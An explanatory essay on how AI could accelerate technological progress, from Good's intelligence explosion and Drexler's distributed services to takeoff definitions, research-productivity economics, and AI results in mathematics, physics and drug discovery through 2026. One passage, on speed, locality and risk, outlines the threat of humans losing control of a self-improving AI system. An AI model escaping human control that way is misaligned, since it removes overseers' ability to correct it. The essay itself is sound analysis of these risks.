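# How AI could speed up technological progress across a whole economy: speed, location and risk

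## One system improving itself, or a whole economy inventing faster

Over the long run, economies grow richer mostly because people find better ways of doing things, such as growing higher-yielding crops or making cheaper steel and faster chips. Much of that improvement comes from research and development, and artificial intelligence can do a growing part of this work. The result could be society-wide acceleration, which is faster technological progress across many fields, firms and countries because AI does more of the research and other work.

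In a better-known but narrower idea, one AI system improves its own design, uses its new capability to improve the design again, and soon far surpasses everyone else. Both ideas rest on a feedback loop, in which the output of a process becomes an input to its next round. The loop increases one machine's intelligence in the narrower idea, and the knowledge, tools and money of a whole economy in the wider one. For example, AI might help chemists find a better material that makes batteries cheaper. Cheaper batteries then lower the cost of power, cheaper power makes it possible to run more computers, and some of the profit pays for more research.

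In late 2026 AI already does a good deal of research work, most visibly in mathematics and software. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof, which he worked out with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has helped to solve since September. In software, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, though people were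 still clearly better at choosing which problems to work on. Most of the economy lies outside mathematics and code, and Understanding AI points out that it is uncertain how far AI's skill extends beyond those fields.

### Good's machine

The idea of a self-improving machine goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

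The argument gives a reason to expect another round of improvement but doesn't establish how large each round will be, and the outcome depends on that size. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better, the successor adds 5 more, and each later gain is half the one before. Even if the rounds continue forever, the total gain never passes 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes Chalmers and treats the question as open, to be settled by finding out what returns an AI gets from using its abilities to improve those abilities.

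Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If the gains hold up from round to round, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in capability. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that its models cannot yet do this.

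### A separate thesis

Writers distinguished early between fast technological progress in general and the creation of superhuman intellect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching some "singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essential part of the singularity, and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

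Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, wrote that it is "not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". His example was a model by the economist Robin Hanson, his long-standing opponent in this debate, in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. The model contains no mind smarter than the humans it copies, and it doesn't address whether smarter minds could build still smarter ones. Conversely, Good's machine could do much of its improving inside one data centre while the economy outside grew at its usual pace.

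### Improvement without a self

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, accepted that AI would speed up AI development but denied that this requires any system to improve itself. He described a technology base that advances "at AI speed" in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018). His book-length report of the same title (Drexler, 2019) gives the full argument.

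Drexler's argument starts from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of tasks such as devising training methods, building tests, searching for good network designs and laying out chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires general intelligence. Anyone who expects AI to take over human tasks in general should expect it to take over these too, a few at a time. Each task AI takes over speeds up the research that brings the next within reach. Drexler's early examples were programs that already beat human experts at designing certain neural networks and choosing training settings.

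In this chain, many separate tools improve a shared stock of methods, and no machine rewrites itself. Each tool performs what Drexler calls a service, and one of those services is developing new services. Agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, are products of this process. Drexler also argued that people would have little reason to build a self-improving system, because it would be harder to make and any technique good enough to power it would first be useful for speeding up ordinary development in the open.

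Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes an example from before the current AI boom. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas for adjusting each type of neural network during training, which was slow and error-prone. Software then automated the mathematics, which let far more people build networks and helped start the rise of deep learning. The software sped up the field that made it, although no program had improved itself.

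Drexler's review of the report after four years, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, found that its general model of AI development still fitted, but conceded two points. First, Drexler had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, whereas a single language model translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. Second, general agents looked easier to build than the report had supposed, and likely to be built despite its arguments against them. The evidence from Anthropic falls between the two pictures. One family of general models does much of the work on its own successors, which resembles Good's machine, but people in the organisation set the goals, and many copies and tools share the labour.

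The 2019 report is still mainly about AI making better AI. Drexler's later essays consider technology more broadly. *The Platform* divides the building of anything complex into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually speed up every stage. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that this capacity can be used to expand itself, AI included. There are therefore two distinctions, which are easy to confuse. One is whether improvement happens inside a single system or across many. The other is whether only AI improves quickly or technology in general does.

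### The vocabulary of growth

Economists measure an economy's technology by total factor productivity (TFP), its output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose a bakery with ten workers and two ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day. If it doubles both workers and ovens and makes 2,000 loaves, its output doubles but its TFP stays the same. If a better method lets the original workers and ovens make 1,100 loaves, TFP rises by 10%. AI can raise output in both ways, by serving as additional labour and by discovering better methods.

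An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a laboratory spends 10% more and makes 4% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to spending is 0.4. Many disagreements about AI and growth are about the size of a few elasticities.

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. An economy of 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 103, then 106.1, and doubles about every 23 years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage keeps rising, so that each doubling is faster than the last. If the same economy took 8 years to double, then 4, then 2, then 1, it would reach 1,600 after 15 years, compared with about 367 if it had kept doubling every 8 years. If the pattern continued, the economy would double infinitely many times before year 16. The date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite is called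 a singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

Growth can be very fast without being superexponential. An economy that keeps doubling every month is growing exponentially. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which tries to map the disagreements among forecasters, assumes that doubling times will keep getting shorter if there is an intelligence explosion, and that growth will switch once to a faster but steady exponential if there isn't.

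The speed of a feedback loop also depends on its generation time, the time one round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Had the pile reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. The same return per round produces much faster growth if an AI can rewrite its software at once than if it must first wait for a new chip factory.

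### Speed, locality and risk profile

Yudkowsky orders the possible outcomes by their returns. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of improvement yields less than the last and the process dies out. In "intelligence combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work, no single system matters much compared with billions of people, and economic growth rises gradually to a far higher rate. In an intelligence explosion, one system gets large and quick returns on improving itself and pulls ahead of the rest. He warns that this single scale combines several things that could vary independently. Three measures help to distinguish them.

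The vocabulary for speed is the most confused. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a noticeable effect on the world to transforming it, and people who call a takeoff "slow" or "fast" may be measuring different things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures the calendar time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be much faster than growth of 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Other definitions are based on the share of economic activity that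 autonomous AI systems carry out, or on whether capability departs suddenly from its past trend.

The same events can count as a fairly fast takeoff under one of these definitions and a slow one under the other. Suppose AI passes from human level to superintelligence within a month, but laws, construction times and customers who are slow to adopt it then keep economic growth slow for a decade. Under Bostrom's definition, which is based on elapsed time, that is a moderate takeoff, close to fast. Under Christiano's, it is slow, or not a takeoff at all if output never doubles within a year. Any claim about speed therefore needs to specify what is speeding up and whether the figure is a length of time or a rate of growth.

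Locality is how far the acceleration stays confined to one system, firm or country. It is most local when a single system improves itself with almost no outside help, and least local when the whole world's research and industry improve everyone's technology. Fast progress is not necessarily local. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* interprets Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion in which many comparably powerful systems share the gains, and notes that even explosive progress could be uniform enough that no project pulls ahead.

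The two processes differ in which harms they make likely, how suddenly those harms would come and how much warning people would get. The classic fear about a single self-improving system is that people would lose control of it. Good's remark about the last invention, as Drexler quotes it, included the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom thought a slow takeoff fairly safe because it leaves people time to coordinate and to solve the control problem. In Drexler's distributed process, failures, criminal use, destabilising weapons and economic disruption could all arrive sooner than people expect, and in more acute forms. Drexler judged the most extreme dangers relatively avoidable on this path, but added that they too could come early, because a dangerous agent would be easier to build in a world rich in AI services.

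## How AI speeds up research within one field

Technological progress across a society starts to speed up in individual research projects. A field advances faster if its projects take less time, if more of them run at once, or if fewer of them fail. How much AI can help depends on the steps a project involves, and the search for a new drug includes most of the steps found in research.

### From the question to the approved product

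In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide a research project into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, producing designs and testing them. Their running example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein.

A research question often starts with a pattern nobody had noticed. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan used machine learning to find which features of a defendant's face predict whether a judge will release them before trial. Their algorithm gradually altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release, and people then compared the altered faces with the originals and described the differences. The two features that stood out were how well groomed the defendants looked and how full their faces were. A researcher might have guessed that grooming matters, but probably not the fullness of the face.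 A similar search through patient data could find an unexpected protein for a drug to target.

The team then needs an idea that explains the pattern, and most new ideas combine old ones. Thirty existing ideas can combine in more than a billion ways, so scientists use judgement to ignore nearly all the combinations. Language models can suggest combinations that draw on more fields than any one person knows. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in March 2026 that people would remain better than AI at judging such suggestions for about ten years. AI's results in mathematics since then make that assumption less safe, at least in that field.

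AI has so far helped most with design, the step from an idea to specific candidates. The best-known case is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaFold, says a problem suits AI when it has too many possibilities to check one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to learn from. The search for a molecule that binds to a given target often meets all three conditions, but research on a disease with only a few dozen recorded patients may lack enough data.

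Next, someone has to make the molecules and see whether they bind. AI can direct laboratory robots and help choose what to measure, but it can't make cells divide much faster. Analysing the results is easier to speed up. According to the economics newsletter Noahpinion, OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work on one dataset, which records how disrupting individual genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Each agent took one disruption, analysed the cells' response, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI's team estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would need months to a year. The agents produced leads for further experiments, which someone still had to carry out.

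Finally, a drug has to pass trials in people and a regulator's review. AI can help to select patients, monitor the data and draft the application. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless the regulator accepts an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour. Hassabis has said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Agrawal and colleagues quote him, but they also say clinical trials could limit overall progress for a long time.

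### Faster work, more attempts and better choices

AI can speed up research in a field in three ways. It can do the same task in less time, such as finishing a literature review in an hour instead of a month. It can make many attempts in parallel, as the agents did with the mouse brain data. It can also improve the choice of what to test, so a laboratory wastes less effort on failures.

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) uses a model of prioritised search to work out the value of choosing better which designs to test. A researcher faces a huge set of possible designs. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a hunch or an AI system, gives each design a probability of success. The researcher tests the designs in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. The search ends when a test succeeds, or when the next design's chance of success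 is too low to justify the cost of testing it. For example, if a success is worth $10 million and a test costs $100,000, any design with at least a 1% chance of success is worth testing.

Suppose the best candidates that the old ranking method picks each have a 2% chance of success, and AI finds candidates with a 10% chance. The probability of at least one success in ten tests rises from 18% to 65%. If there are plenty of such candidates, the average number of tests needed for a success falls from 50 to 10, though each test takes as long as before.

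Better predictions can reduce testing by ruling out designs that used to look worth trying. They can also raise other designs above the 1% threshold, in which case the researcher may run more tests than before and find more designs that work.

The time each test takes also affects how a laboratory should organise its work. If a test takes a year, working through ten candidates one after another could take a decade, so it makes sense to test all ten at once and pay for every test. If a test takes a day, testing them one at a time takes ten days at most, and the laboratory can stop at the first success and use each result to choose the next candidate. Agrawal and colleagues therefore find two coherent arrangements: slow tests run in parallel and fast tests run in sequence. Better predictions may not be enough to move a laboratory from the first to the second, because it must also invest in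 faster testing and reorganise its work.

A "self-driving lab" fully automates fast sequential testing. An AI proposes an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the AI learns from the result before proposing the next. This suits some work in chemistry and materials science, where a robot can get an answer quickly, but not questions that only a long trial in patients can answer.

### Why the slow steps set the limit

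Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 weeks of thinking and computing and 40 weeks of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking and computing ten times faster, they take 6 weeks instead of 60. The laboratory work still takes 40, so the project takes 46 weeks and runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if the thinking and computing took no time, the project would still need 40 weeks, so it could run at most 2.5 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

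The most that AI can speed up research in a field depends almost entirely on how much of the work it can't make faster. In mathematics that share is very small, because computers can quickly check even very long proofs. If thinking and computing take up 99% of a project's time, making them ten times faster makes the whole project 9.2 times faster. In the late stages of drug development, the shares are closer to the reverse. If thinking and computing take up only 10% of the time, the same AI makes the project about 10% faster.

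Running more projects at once doesn't shorten any of them. Ten teams of AI researchers could complete ten of the 46-week projects side by side, but only with enough laboratory space and equipment for ten. Choosing experiments better can shorten a project, because it reduces the amount of slow laboratory work. If AI also halves the number of experiments the project needs, the laboratory work falls to 20 weeks and the total to 26, making the project 3.8 times faster.

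Agrawal and colleagues calculate scientific productivity by multiplying together the productivity of each of the four stages in their model. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 molecules a year and 1% of them bind to their target, giving it one success a year. If AI raises that share to 5%, the laboratory gets five successes with the same equipment. The room for further gains shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%, and a molecule that binds to its target may still fail in patients.

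Past automation of research is consistent with the idea that slow steps hold projects back. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that software libraries have automated much of the programming in research and that machines have replaced a good deal of manual lab work. Neither led to a surge in discoveries. This is only indirect evidence about AI, which can take over many more kinds of tasks than a software library can.

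### How much of a researcher's job is thinking

In the same Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett tried to estimate how much research work a reasoning system could do. They looked at the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning skill with language, logic or mathematics. Those six are standardising drug doses and procedures, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, conferring with health departments, and advising doctors. Only one of them is among the five tasks the survey ranks as most important. The top-ranked task is following strict safety procedures with toxic materials.

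Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed abstract reasoning alone, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. Again, much of the work required more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could automate research completely.

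The count of six is too low for the AI agents of late 2026. Of the eight tasks that failed the test, three clearly require physical work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue and cell samples, and operating instruments such as electron microscopes. The other five, which include planning studies, evaluating the effects of drugs and investigating the causes of disease, mix laboratory work with reading, planning and data analysis. OpenAI's agents did much of that desk work on the mouse brain data. If agents could do everything in those five tasks, the count would rise to 11 of 14. The actual count is lower because each of the five depends on experiments that a person or robot has to run.

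The number of tasks AI can automate is a poor guide to how much it would speed up research. O*NET ranks tasks by importance but doesn't record how much time each adds to a project. If the three manual tasks account for most of a project's length, automating the other 11 would free up a lot of researchers' time, but each project would still be slow.

### Ideas get harder to find

Faster projects don't raise a field's rate of progress for good if each advance makes the next one harder. Economists describe this with the ideas production function:

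dA/dt = d · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as an economy's TFP or the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is research effort, measured in researchers or in the spending that would hire them. The d on the right is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much yearly progress rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress, but if it is below 1, progress less than doubles because some of them duplicate one another's work.

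The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of technology is d · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as the level of technology, A, rises if β is positive. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The standard estimates of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of technology with the growth of research effort in many fields and found that effort had grown far faster almost everywhere. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2017) found that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves about every 13 years, so the country has to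 double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

To estimate β, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" sets λ to 1 and divides the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. In chips, research productivity fell by 7% a year while density grew by 35%, which gives a β of 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by 1.5%, which gives a β above 3 (3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version).

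Each doubling of chip density raises the research needed for further percentage gains by only about 15%, while each doubling of economy-wide TFP multiplies it by more than eight. Research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, because companies kept pouring researchers into a field that was advancing very quickly.

By the formula, a lasting tenfold rise in research effort raises the level of technology in the long run to 10^r times what it would otherwise have been.

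| Field | β | r, if λ is 1 | Long-run effect of ten times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 1.4 to 1.9 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 100,000 times |

The ranges for crops reflect two ways of measuring research effort.

Across the whole economy, ten times the research would eventually raise TFP to roughly twice its old path, with much of the gain coming early. TFP growth would jump from 1.5% to about 15% a year, then fall back as ideas became harder to find. With β at 3.1, TFP would be about 40% above its old path after five years and 60% above it after ten.

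The β of 0.2 for chips is a reasonable summary of about four decades in which research effort grew steadily and engineers kept finding ways to make transistors smaller. It is a poor guide to what would happen if research effort suddenly rose tenfold, because the formula does not account for the size of an atom or the time it takes to build a factory.

A tenfold rise in L means ten times as much of everything that research uses, including laboratories and equipment. AI that makes only the thinking ten times faster has a smaller effect, because slow steps still limit each project. If every project in the economy ran 2.2 times faster, as in the 100-week example, TFP would be about 28% higher in the long run by the same formula.

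### Is the decline about ideas or about people?

The estimates of β assume that research productivity fell because ideas became harder to find. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that part of the fall came from a decline in researchers' average ability. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because far more people go to college. If the most able people would have become researchers anyway, the additional recruits lower the average ability.

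Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their earnings. Researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. In their model, researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. This decline should stop once the research share of the workforce stops rising, so it shouldn't count as a permanent feature of ideas. Removing it makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high.

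In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu report that inventors who first received a patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the gap may not reflect ability, since newcomers may have more to learn before they can contribute. That would be one way ideas really do get harder to find.

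If this argument about ability is right, the formula understates what AI could do. Multiplying r by the same factor of 1.85 raises it from 0.32 to about 0.6, and a tenfold rise in research effort would then raise TFP nearly fourfold. AI also avoids the problem of weaker recruits, since the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. But identical copies may pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ.

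Some evidence also suggests that ideas have not become harder to find at all. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) describes a study in which Teresa Fort and four colleagues examined patenting by all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its labour productivity stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined. This too would mean that extra research yields more than a β of 3.1 implies, if a patent today represents as much of an idea as one did in the 1980s.

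Epoch AI attributes only about half of US TFP growth to research and development, and the rest to things like better management and learning on the job. If that is right, ten times as much research would raise TFP by about 45% in the long run instead of doubling it.

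## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

If slow physical steps limit how much AI can speed up research, its effects should appear first in mathematics, which has almost no such steps, and last in medicine. The evidence up to late 2026 roughly fits that order.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI went from its first fairly famous result in mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis in exactly six months. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a question Paul Erdős had asked about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on September 8 the company announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Few people expected the Riemann result to come next. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA,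 had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis, Understanding AI reports, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

Levent Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers far more important than the original.

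The time AI saved is harder to estimate. On the day of the announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. They are still working through it. If the proof is correct, AI brought the result forward by months rather than decades.

The proof about Yang–Mills theory shows more clearly what AI added. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe the nuclear forces, and the equations' predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory is well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) without simplifying approximations. One of OpenAI's unreleased models wrote such a proof on September 9, according to a company announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked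 proofs, took until October 16. A committee of five outside physicists then checked that the roughly one million lines of code addressed the right problem, and accepted the result on November 10.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the field had too few people to do very complicated work, and AI supplied the labour. Witten sees no such groundwork for the other half of the problem, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and he guesses that a solution is far off. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official statement excludes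 this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. That dispute is about how much of the prize problem OpenAI has solved, and its outcome does not affect the computer-checked result.

In theoretical computer science, AI found faster methods than many researchers thought possible. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and a widely used hypothesis held that no method could do substantially better. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

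Claude found the central algorithm, which calculates only selected entries of a large table of products. It starts from a 1982 matrix multiplication method that splits the calculation into a tree of smaller ones, and skips every branch not needed for the selected entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods and failed. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm and worked out further consequences. Claude checked the main results in Lean.

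None of this makes software faster yet. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and the new method has an enormous fixed overhead. OpenAI's October results also included a faster way to multiply large matrices, the operation that takes up most of the world's computing. But thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has found a case in which it is faster in practice.

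The theory itself moved quickly, however. Computer scientists had spent decades showing how to convert one hard problem into another, mainly to argue that all of them were hard. Those conversions now turned one new algorithm into faster methods for many problems, including comparing RNA structures. Six weeks later, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different 3SUM method and extended it to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not do. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another standard assumption and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true.

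OpenAI's October release gives some idea of AI's success rate. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. Nearly all came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model solved nine of 100 open conjectures. The two sets of problems differ, so the similar rates are probably a coincidence. Still, a 9% success rate is very useful when an attempt takes a few hours of computing.

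Only 127 of the solved problems came with computer-checked code, and OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Even where the code exists, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to the study of 100 conjectures, code can pass every check and still prove something weaker than intended.

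### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists do much of their work with pen and paper too, and AI has made their calculations very cheap. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading researcher about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer, according to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Another physicist reported that Claude took ten hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken him a year.

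How much AI helps physicists by speeding up calculations depends on how much of their time goes into calculating. Daniel Harlow of MIT says that by the time he has a calculation to perform, he is about 95% done. If he means 95% of the time a project takes, even instant calculations would shorten his projects by only about 5%. He finds AI more useful for learning about areas of physics far from his own.

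The number of papers has nevertheless risen sharply. From January to October 2026, physicists posted about 30% more preprints (papers made public before peer review) in high-energy theory than in the same months of 2025. The largest yearly rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Nobody has time to read all the new papers, but Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who runs many agents at once on computing time that Anthropic gives him, thinks the science in many of them is probably solid, though the writing is poor.

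Mathematics preprints also surged in 2026. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) measures the surge with a synthetic control, which combines other data series to estimate what would have happened without the change. This method shows that preprints departed from their expected path, but not that AI was the cause, so the paper uses separate evidence for that. It also argues that checking results is becoming the bottleneck.

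### Chips, materials and automated laboratories

Evidence about physical products is scarcer, and much of it is older and disputed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learning system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who needed months. Google later used the method in several generations of its own AI chips. Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce the work in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng's team had not trained the system in advance and had used too little computing power. Even if Google is right, arranging the blocks is only one step in designing a chip, and a factory then needs months to make it.

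In materials science, AI has produced far more candidate materials than anyone can test. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) predicted 381,000 new stable crystals. The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri looked through the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

It can be hard to tell when automated research has produced a discovery. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley sped up the making of samples, but not the work of identifying them. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials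 was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and chemists already knew the rest.

Automation helps more where a machine can also measure the result reliably. At Yale, Claude runs an experiment on how differently shaped laser pulses affect a rubidium atom. It controls the pulses, collects the data and does a week's worth of human work in a night, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. Logan Wright, who teaches a class there on AI in physics research, wants to build experiments in which machines control every input and output, so that an AI can run them through language and code alone. Many experiments in biology and medicine would be hard to run this way.

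### Biology and drugs

AI has sped up the early part of drug discovery. Noahpinion describes as minor, early efforts the preliminary results from Anthropic's drug research, progress towards a treatment for food allergies that Claude appears to have helped with, and a possible treatment for neurodegenerative disease from OpenAI. When OpenAI's agents analysed the mouse brain data, blinded human experts broadly agreed with them about which findings were new and valuable. This is encouraging, but the experts were judging leads, and most drug leads fail.

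Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, is one of the candidates that got further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical safety studies in early 2021, after about 18 months. *Nature Medicine* published the results of a mid-stage trial in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20. With only 71 patients in total, the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Testing took more than four years after the discovery stage, so even if AI had cut discovery to a single day, the trial results would have arrived only about 18 months sooner.

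AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each stage of testing by the end of 2023. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second, which looks for signs that the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the results would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules and not yet better at choosing which biological process to target.

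### Studies of researchers' output

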